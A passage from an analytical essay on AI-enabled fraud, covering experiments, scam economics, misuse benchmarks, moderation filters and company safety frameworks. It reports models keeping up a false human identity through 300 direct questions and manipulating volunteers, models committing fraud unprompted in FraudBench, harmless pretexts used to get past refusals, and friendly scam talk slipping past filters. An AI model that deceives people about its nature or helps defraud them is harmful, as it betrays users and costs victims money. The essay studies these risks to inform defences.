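The model did best on questions about feelings, such as whether the volunteer could confide in it. The evidence is weaker for reliability, which covers whether a partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting. Someone deciding whether to hand over savings might care more about reliability.

Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one described it as "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI but accepted its denial. The model also forgot a volunteer's name without being found out. In a separate test, the researchers asked each of three models five direct questions about being an AI, 20 times per question. The models kept up the pretence of being human in all 300 attempts.

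### Does the model really get more compliance?

In the most quoted result, 46% of volunteers installed the model's app and 18% installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value alongside it, though they give one for trust. The percentages are closest to 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers.

Since everyone had both partners, the right comparison uses only the people who installed one app and not the other. We can't tell from the percentages how many people that was. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. An exact McNemar test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, then gives p = 0.03. If nobody installed both apps, the split is 10 to 4 and p = 0.18. If three people installed both, p = 0.07,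 so the result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four did.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. The model recommended a productivity app, and its character had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve that app. A volunteer might install the productivity app as a favour or because it sounded more useful. To separate the effect of the request from that of the partner, the researchers could have switched the apps between the partners for half of the volunteers.

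The human partners were beginners, which made them an easy comparison for the model. Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked the months of practice that real scam workers have, and the pressure of forced labour. The partners also chatted as part of their normal jobs, so the model had the advantage of being available at any hour. It would have that advantage in a real scam too, though a scam compound can cover long hours by running shifts.

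The experiment required 15 minutes of conversation a day, so it didn't measure how many people would ignore a wrong-number text from a stranger, which is probably where a scam loses the most people. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave them a university's credibility. And the volunteers had agreed not to discuss the study with anyone until it ended, so they had no friend or relative who might tell them that something was odd. These conditions should raise trust in both partners, so they don't explain why the model did better, but they make 46% a poor estimate of what a stranger could achieve.

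The ten withdrawals matter for the same reason. The researchers attribute them to time commitment or interest, and scammers worry about targets losing interest. If all ten had refused to install anything, the rates among the 32 people who enrolled would have been 31% and 13%.

Installing an app costs nothing, and the conversations lasted a week, while real scams can take months. The researchers argue that real rates could be higher because university volunteers are harder to deceive than typical targets. The volunteers may know more about technology, but real targets also have money at stake.

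When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed some difference between the partners, though Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight. People who expect to meet chatbots may act on such clues during the conversation, and the model's advantage could shrink as more of the public learns to look for them.

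The experiment still gives fairly good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep a willing person engaged for a week and earn at least as much trust as a newly trained human. It gives much weaker evidence that the model can persuade more people to do something.

### Other tests on people

Scammers were the unwitting subjects of a larger comparison in *Send to which account?*. For the first 120 days of the email deployment, the system sent the model's messages unedited after a safety check. For another 34 days, people could edit the messages before they were sent.

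| | Model alone | Model with human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers contacted | 1,865 | 773 |
| Answered | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| Gave account details, of all contacted | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Average time until they did | 8.9 days | 3.8 days |

Human editing made no difference to how many scammers gave up an account, and the editors sent 69% of the model's suggestions unchanged. They seem to have worked faster, but the second phase was too short to include many slow disclosures, and other things may have changed between the two phases. Still, the model got information out of experienced deceivers, who had a reason to watch for fakes, about as well on its own as with help. But scammers want to keep talking to anyone who might pay, a reason ordinary people don't have to answer a stranger.

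Earlier experiments tested a single step. In the phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, the AI system and the human expert each got about 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The gain came from tailoring the message to the recipient. These rates are thousands of times higher than Storm's, but the recipients had joined a study and the emails reached their inboxes. A click also requires much less trust than a payment.

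In 2024, Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang tested voice agents that completed about 36% of attempts at common phone scams, such as getting a victim's login details and using them on a real website. The researchers played the victims and went along with the scam, so the failures mostly reflect the software's trouble with websites and speech. The result helped show what a model could do technically, but it doesn't measure how many people would believe the caller. Gressel and colleagues' experiment goes further because its volunteers could refuse.

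### Which unknown rate matters most

The decoy data gives a better estimate of what a failed conversation costs. In the average conversation Spokoyny and colleagues recorded, scammers sent about 30 of the 44 messages. A worker who earns $2 an hour and sends 40 messages an hour costs 5 cents per message, so a typical failure cost about $1.50 in labor, far below the $20 in the worked example. A target who backs out after months would cost much more, but scammers seem to give up on most people well before that.

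In the same study, the researchers paid about $2 a day for their model at peak usage. Seven weeks at that price would cost $98, or 13 cents for each of the 765 conversations. This excludes the cost of the people who supervised the system. A scammer's model would also have to send more messages than a decoy, though software can split one reply into several.

Answering everyone who replies is then worthwhile only if the share of them who pay reaches Herley's threshold, C/(G + C). The table uses the two payment sizes from earlier examples.

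| Cost of a failed conversation | $70 per victim | $2,000 per victim |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (the worked example) | 22% | 1% |
| $1.50 (a worker) | 2.1% | 0.07% |
| $0.13 (a model) | 0.19% | 0.007% |

Nobody knows what share of the people who reply to a scam go on to pay. The closest measured figures are for people who visited sites advertised in Storm's spam, of whom 0.27% tried to buy something and about 8% ran a free program. If the share for scams lies in that range, a scammer who takes $2,000 from each victim can already afford to have workers answer everyone who replies, and so doesn't need cheap models to avoid filtering out people who are unlikely to pay.

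Whether answering every reply to a $70 scam is profitable depends on the missing figure, the share of repliers who pay. If 0.27% pay, human workers lose money and a model makes a small profit. If 8% pay, both are profitable. If bans and reports add $2 to the cost of every failure, the break-even rate rises to 4.8% for workers and 3% for a model, so at 0.27% both would lose money by answering everyone.

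The reply rate is even more uncertain, but it affects workers and models equally. Doubling it doubles the number of conversations and victims. It matters to the comparison only when it is so low that finding people costs more than talking to them. At a hundredth of a cent per message and Storm's rate of one response in 33,000, each response would cost $3.30, more than twice as much as a worker's conversation. At the 0.2% estimated from Koorimannil's records, each would cost 5 cents.

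The remaining question is how well a model persuades compared with a worker. The next table shows the fewest victims a model must defraud to earn at least as much as a worker from the same replies, as a share of the number the worker would defraud. In the top left case, where the worker loses money, it shows the share the model needs to break even.

| Share who would pay a worker | $70 per victim | $2,000 per victim |
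|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 69% | 75% |
| 8% | 78% | 99% |

In the bottom right case, 1,000 replies bring a worker 80 victims and $160,000, while the failed conversations cost only $1,380. A model saves most of that $1,380, but losing even one victim, worth $2,000 on average, would cancel the saving. For scams that take large sums from promising targets, a small difference in persuasion therefore matters more than the entire wage bill. If the model were two and a half times as persuasive as a worker, as the app results suggest when taken at face value, it would be worth using even if it cost more than the worker.

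This comparison assumes that the scammer has enough workers to answer everyone. The scammers on Craigslist may have had time for only a fifth of their targets. If the workers here have time for only 500 of the 1,000 people, they find 40 victims. A model that is half as persuasive would also find 40 if it replaced the workers and answered all 1,000 people. If it instead answered only the 500 people the workers had no time for, it would find another 20, bringing the total to 60.

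## What follows for misuse threat models and uplift estimates

Many tests of AI and fraud have a model write a scam message, then count how many people the message fools. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. That result is useful for phishing, where one click may be enough, but testing only the message can give the wrong answer for scams that depend on conversation.

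In the earlier comparison of two letters, the convincing letter would score twice as high as the absurd one on a message test, even when failed conversations cost so much that sending the convincing letter loses money. Once replies are cheap enough for the scammer to switch to the convincing letter, the number of victims doubles, but the letters' scores would stay the same.

### Uplift as a change in the best strategy

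A better measure of uplift is the difference in victims or profit between the scammer's best strategy with the model and their best strategy with the best alternative already available. The difference in victims measures the harm, while the difference in profit indicates whether scammers would bother to switch. Putting the model's price into the old strategy isn't enough, because a scammer whose costs fall will pursue different people.

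The best alternative to the model may be coerced labour, which costs about $1.50 per failed conversation if the decoy data is representative. The table applies both that figure and the original $20 to the million people in the worked example. The model costs two cents per failed conversation in both cases.

| Best alternative | Other costs per failure, which the model doesn't reduce | Victims before | Victims with the model | Uplift |
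|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at $20 | none | 5 | 98 | 19-fold |
| Workers at $18 | $2 | 5 | 36 | 7-fold |
| Workers at $1.50 | none | 42 | 98 | 2-fold |
| Workers at $1.50 | $2 | 25 | 36 | 1.4-fold |

The same software gives an uplift of 1.4-fold to 19-fold. An estimate therefore means little unless readers know what the scammer would otherwise use, which costs stay the same, and any limit on how many payments the scammer can collect.

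A scam can do a lot of harm even when the uplift is low. The compound in the third row was already defrauding 42 people in every million before it had a model.

### Four ways to add victims

A model can lower C, the cost of a failed attempt. It can also persuade people whom a human scammer would have lost, which raises the conversion rate, or get better at picking out the people who will pay. Finally, it can bring in new scammers. These effects don't simply add up, because the value of persuasion and selection depends on C:

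| Change to the worked example | Victims if a failure costs $20 | Victims if it costs two cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 98 |
| Twice as many viable targets | 21 | 199 |
| A 95% selector instead of a 90% one | 21 | 98 |

When failures are expensive, doubling the number of viable targets quadruples the number of victims. The best slope halves, so the scammer loosens the cut-off and catches about 10% of viable targets instead of 5%, from a pool twice as large. When failures cost two cents, the scammer already catches nearly all viable targets, so doubling their number only doubles the number of victims.

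If each conversation costs $20, a better way of selecting targets quadruples the number of victims. If each costs two cents, it adds no victims, though it saves the scammer about 210,000 conversations, worth roughly $4,000. Selection becomes valuable again if a person has to take over at the end to complete the fraud.

The baseline is different for new entrants, who would not otherwise be running scams. Their baseline is zero victims, so everyone they defraud counts as uplift, except people who would have lost the money to another scammer.

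Google's lawsuit against a group it calls the "Outsider Enterprise" suggests how newcomers get into fraud. According to This Week in Fintech, the group sold access to a phishing platform from $88 a week, so that people with little skill could set up fake sites. Members allegedly used Google's own Gemini model to write code for some of the pages. The platform made fake websites and, as described, did not talk to victims. Newcomers to long scams would need a similar service that handles conversation.

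### Tests of persuasion

OpenAI's MakeMePay has two models talk to each other. As Squire describes it, one model is told to act as a successful con artist, and the other is told that it has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. The test records how often the second model pays and how much. Google DeepMind's Money Talks measures whether a model can talk people, rather than another model, into giving money away.

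These tests provide evidence about the conversion rate. They start with a target who is already in the conversation, so they leave out the search for people who will reply and the weeks of contact in a long scam. Neither measures what the scammer would have achieved with a human worker, or what happens to the money afterwards.

Simulations between models can cover many more kinds of fraud. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) contains 18,648 fictional dialogues, spread almost evenly across ten types, including romance scams, fake investments and police impersonation. It tests eight models as both attacker and defender, in Chinese and English. The simulation can rank the models, but the ranking applies to real scams only if the models would rank in the same order against people. Simulated victims also can't lose real savings or ask a relative for advice.

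### Advice for a human scammer

Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much useful help a model gives someone planning a fraud. They worked with law enforcement and policy experts to choose romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives as test cases. They wrote a version of each for a lone criminal without technical skills, one with them, and an organised group.

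Each test had 12 prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, gathering information, creating false identities or documents, engaging the target, avoiding detection and scaling up. In one version the user openly stated a criminal purpose, and in another the user asked for the same information under a harmless pretext, such as research for a security talk. The prompts were fixed, so the simulated criminal never adapted to an answer.

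The researchers ran 1,674 of these tests on 14 models in various settings, for a total of 20,088 prompts, and repeated each five times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two six-point scales. *Actionability* measures whether the answer contains material the criminal could use, where 2 means generic information and 4 means ready for immediate use. *Information access* measures whether the answer gathers information better than a web search would.

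| | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All answers scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All answers scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Answers from "uncensored" models scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The two uncensored models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and other people had retrained them to remove the safety guardrails. One, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted actionability under the harmless pretext, at 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher.

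A harmless pretext raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. It made the most difference for identity theft, where the prompts were more technical and models refused nearly all the openly criminal ones. The effect was smaller for romance scams and executive impersonation, where Mai and colleagues suggest the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear. Instructions meant to switch off a model's safety rules made no measurable difference, though the researchers tried only simple ones.

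The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. It adds that the most harmful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing guardrails. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the paper. The two uncensored models gave only about one in 15 of the answers. If 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability, they would account for about a quarter of all answers that did. The rest came from models that nobody had deliberately uncensored, including some that still had their developers' safety training.

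The study's baseline was also the experts' judgment of what a criminal could find with an ordinary search; nobody ran the searches. The grader was less reliable than the experts on actionability. It agreed with them at 0.72, while they agreed with each other at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current models provide gives relatively little uplift for fraud. This may well be right for the 14 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, but automated conversation could still give a large uplift. A scam compound could use a model to replace the workers who talk to victims, even if that model scored 2 on every question in this study, because the compound doesn't need it to explain how romance scams work.

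The researchers cite a related criticism by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, who argue that capability tests can misjudge risk because they overlook lower costs, lower barriers to entry and scale. In the study, for example, models gave novice criminals and organised groups nearly the same answers, which are probably much more useful to novices.

### Fraud without a fraudster

*FraudBench* (Kolt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models commit fraud when nobody tells them to. Legal experts checked its 159 scenarios, which are based on US court cases. In one, a company has paid for a product test, and the model can choose whether to tell customers the test was independent. Each scenario comes in three versions, in which the model advises a user, drafts a message for the user to send, or acts on the user's behalf.

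Across 20 models, and without any pressure to cheat, the fraud rate was 3.0% when models gave advice, 14.7% when they wrote drafts and 21.4% when they acted directly. Rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to over 40%. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them, and sometimes committed fraud despite identifying the legal risk. Instructing them to obey the law reduced fraud, and instructing them to maximise profit increased it.

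These rates don't measure uplift for a scammer, who can tell the model to deceive people. They are more relevant to honest businesses that give a model too much freedom. But the sevenfold difference between advice and action is a reason for caution about tests that only ask for advice, including the one by Mai and colleagues. A model that avoids recommending fraud may still commit it when it writes to the customer itself.

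| Test | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay | Whether a simulated target pays, and how much | Finding targets, long contact, real people |
| Money Talks | Whether people give money away | Finding targets, long contact, collecting stolen money |
| Mai and colleagues | How useful the answers are to a criminal | The conversation with the victim, and payment |
| *FraudBench* | Whether the model deceives without instructions to do so | The whole funnel of a deliberate scam |
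| Gressel and colleagues | Trust and compliance after a week | Replies to strangers, and payment |
| Squire | What happens to a simulated buyer's money | Real buyers, accounts, adverts, moving money |

Squire's test comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts payments and so registers a model that protects the buyer without ever refusing.

None of these tests measures how well a model selects targets, which could matter a great deal where closers are scarce. Investigators with chat logs from a scam compound could have a model rank the targets by how likely they were to pay, using only the first few days of each conversation. They could then check the ranking against payment records and compare its accuracy with that of the workers' own choices of whom to drop. The difference would be the uplift from selection, measured without deceiving anyone.

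### Safeguards as a cost

AI companies can't change how many people would believe a scam, but they can make it more expensive to run. Suppose a company bans a scammer's account after n conversations, and a new account costs the scammer A. If the conversation itself costs two cents, each failure costs about:

C = $0.02 + A/n

If replacing a banned account costs $10, an invented figure, and the ban comes after 50 conversations, each failure costs the scammer 22 cents. Pursuing everyone is no longer profitable, but the scammer in the worked example still finds about 80 victims, down from 98. If the ban comes after five conversations, each failure costs about $2 and the number of victims falls to about 35. Bans therefore have to come early to protect most people, but in a romance scam the first five conversations may contain nothing about money.

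Refusals add little to C beyond the cost of finding another model.

### Why friendly conversation passes the filters

Gressel and colleagues tested whether automatic filters would detect the early stages of a romance-baiting scam. They chose three tools that developers can use to screen messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective.

The researchers couldn't send real victims' messages to outside companies for ethical reasons, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 scam conversations. Each covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. GPT-4.1 then checked that the expected tactics were present, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. The researchers also generated 250 conversations each for tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chat. They counted a whole conversation as flagged if a tool flagged any message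 in it.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers then read the romance-baiting messages that the tools had flagged and judged every flag to be a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for instance, had classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. All three tools therefore had a correct detection rate of zero.

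Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands for money. But at the trust-building stage of a romance scam, the scammer asks about the target's day and remembers the answer. Each message is harmless on its own and could have come from an honest friend. OpenAI's tool and Perspective mainly detect abusive language, so they missed the cruder scams as well.

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance conversations and only one of the ordinary ones. Even mistaken flags could help identify scams if they were that much more common in them. But the ordinary chats may have been shorter, and a filter has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in a week-long conversation.

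The test also doesn't measure how well AI companies can detect scammers on their own services. A company can see much more than a single message, including the instructions that give the model a false identity and the many conversations that reuse the same life story. OpenAI presumably used evidence like this to find the networks in its published reports, since the moderation tool was unlikely to have flagged them.

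Gressel and colleagues, who reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, propose detecting scams from the course of a whole conversation, for example from intimacy that develops unusually fast and then turns to money. This method can also miss scams. If a human closer takes over before anyone mentions an investment, the company whose model wrote the early messages never sees the turn to money.

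A company looking for scams also faces Herley's problem of rare targets. Suppose a million people use a service for long, friendly role-play, and 1,000 of them are running scams. A detector that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 scammers and 9,990 innocent users. Banning everyone flagged would be hard to defend, and having staff review each case costs money. The company will probably set a stricter cut-off and let more scammers through, just as a scammer with expensive labour passes up viable targets.

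### Bans and open-weight models

A company can't raise a scammer's costs by more than the cost of switching to another model. If a banned scammer can move to a cheap open-weight model such as DeepSeek for a small one-off cost, even a perfect ban on the first model hardly changes C.

Businesses that host open-weight models could also ban scammers. Squire reached every model through such services, so they are a possible point of control. But a scammer can instead download a model and run it privately, where no one can refuse them service. The uncensored Llama model that gave Mai and colleagues the most usable answers is small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card.

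Refusals by the leading companies still protect people if the open models that fraudsters use instead are less persuasive. If the best open model persuades 10% fewer people, refusals spare up to about a tenth of the victims. Narang, a commentator in SecurityBrief US, describes free models such as DeepSeek and Qwen as nearly equal to paid ones. That would make the benefit small, but Narang is describing models in general and gives no measurement of how well they deceive people.

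Many criminals also still use mainstream AI products. Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud protection, expects ChatGPT to remain the one fraudsters use most, because it is familiar and good at many tasks. It also says that some supposedly independent criminal chatbots are only wrappers, software that passes requests to somebody else's model. A provider that bans the account behind a wrapper can cut off all the wrapper's customers at once. The provider can also keep the records as evidence, which makes the scammer more likely to be exposed.

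Bans are likely to work best against newcomers and people who use ordinary chatbot accounts. They will do much less against a group with one competent engineer. Uplift estimates should treat these attackers separately, because a safeguard that stops many beginners may have no effect on the syndicate that takes most of the money.

### Fraud in the laboratories' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections each one requires. These frameworks have mostly not covered fraud. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and the company reported MakeMePay results in that category. OpenAI removed the category in the April 2025 revision and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning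 and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. All three companies ban fraud in their terms of use.

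OpenAI's 2025 criteria contain the main arguments for leaving fraud out of the risks that AI companies track. A tracked risk had to be measurable, new and capable of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be sudden or impossible to remedy. Fraud is old, and its losses build up over months, so banks, police and AI companies have time to respond. Frameworks like OpenAI's also work mainly by delaying a model's release until it has enough safeguards. Delaying one company's model would prevent little fraud if an open model could run the same scam for half a cent.

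The size of the losses is the best argument on the other side. The FTC estimates that fraud in the United States cost nearly $200 billion in 2024, already close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If automated conversation raised that figure by half, the increase would be nearly $100 billion a year. No single incident would look like a catastrophe, so a framework that applies only to catastrophic incidents would never cover these losses.

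Slow harm is easier to remedy only if someone notices it, and no one can tell from the official loss figures how much AI contributes. Many victims never get their money back, so for them the harm is permanent even if total losses grow slowly.

Fraud may need different treatment from biological weapons. Continuous monitoring suits it better than a threshold for release, because a test before release can't establish how many strangers will answer, how soon accounts get banned or whether the scammer can collect the money. Most of that evidence appears only once people are using the model. AI companies already report some of the networks they shut down. They could also publish how many conversations a scam account typically holds before they ban it, which is the n in the formula for C.
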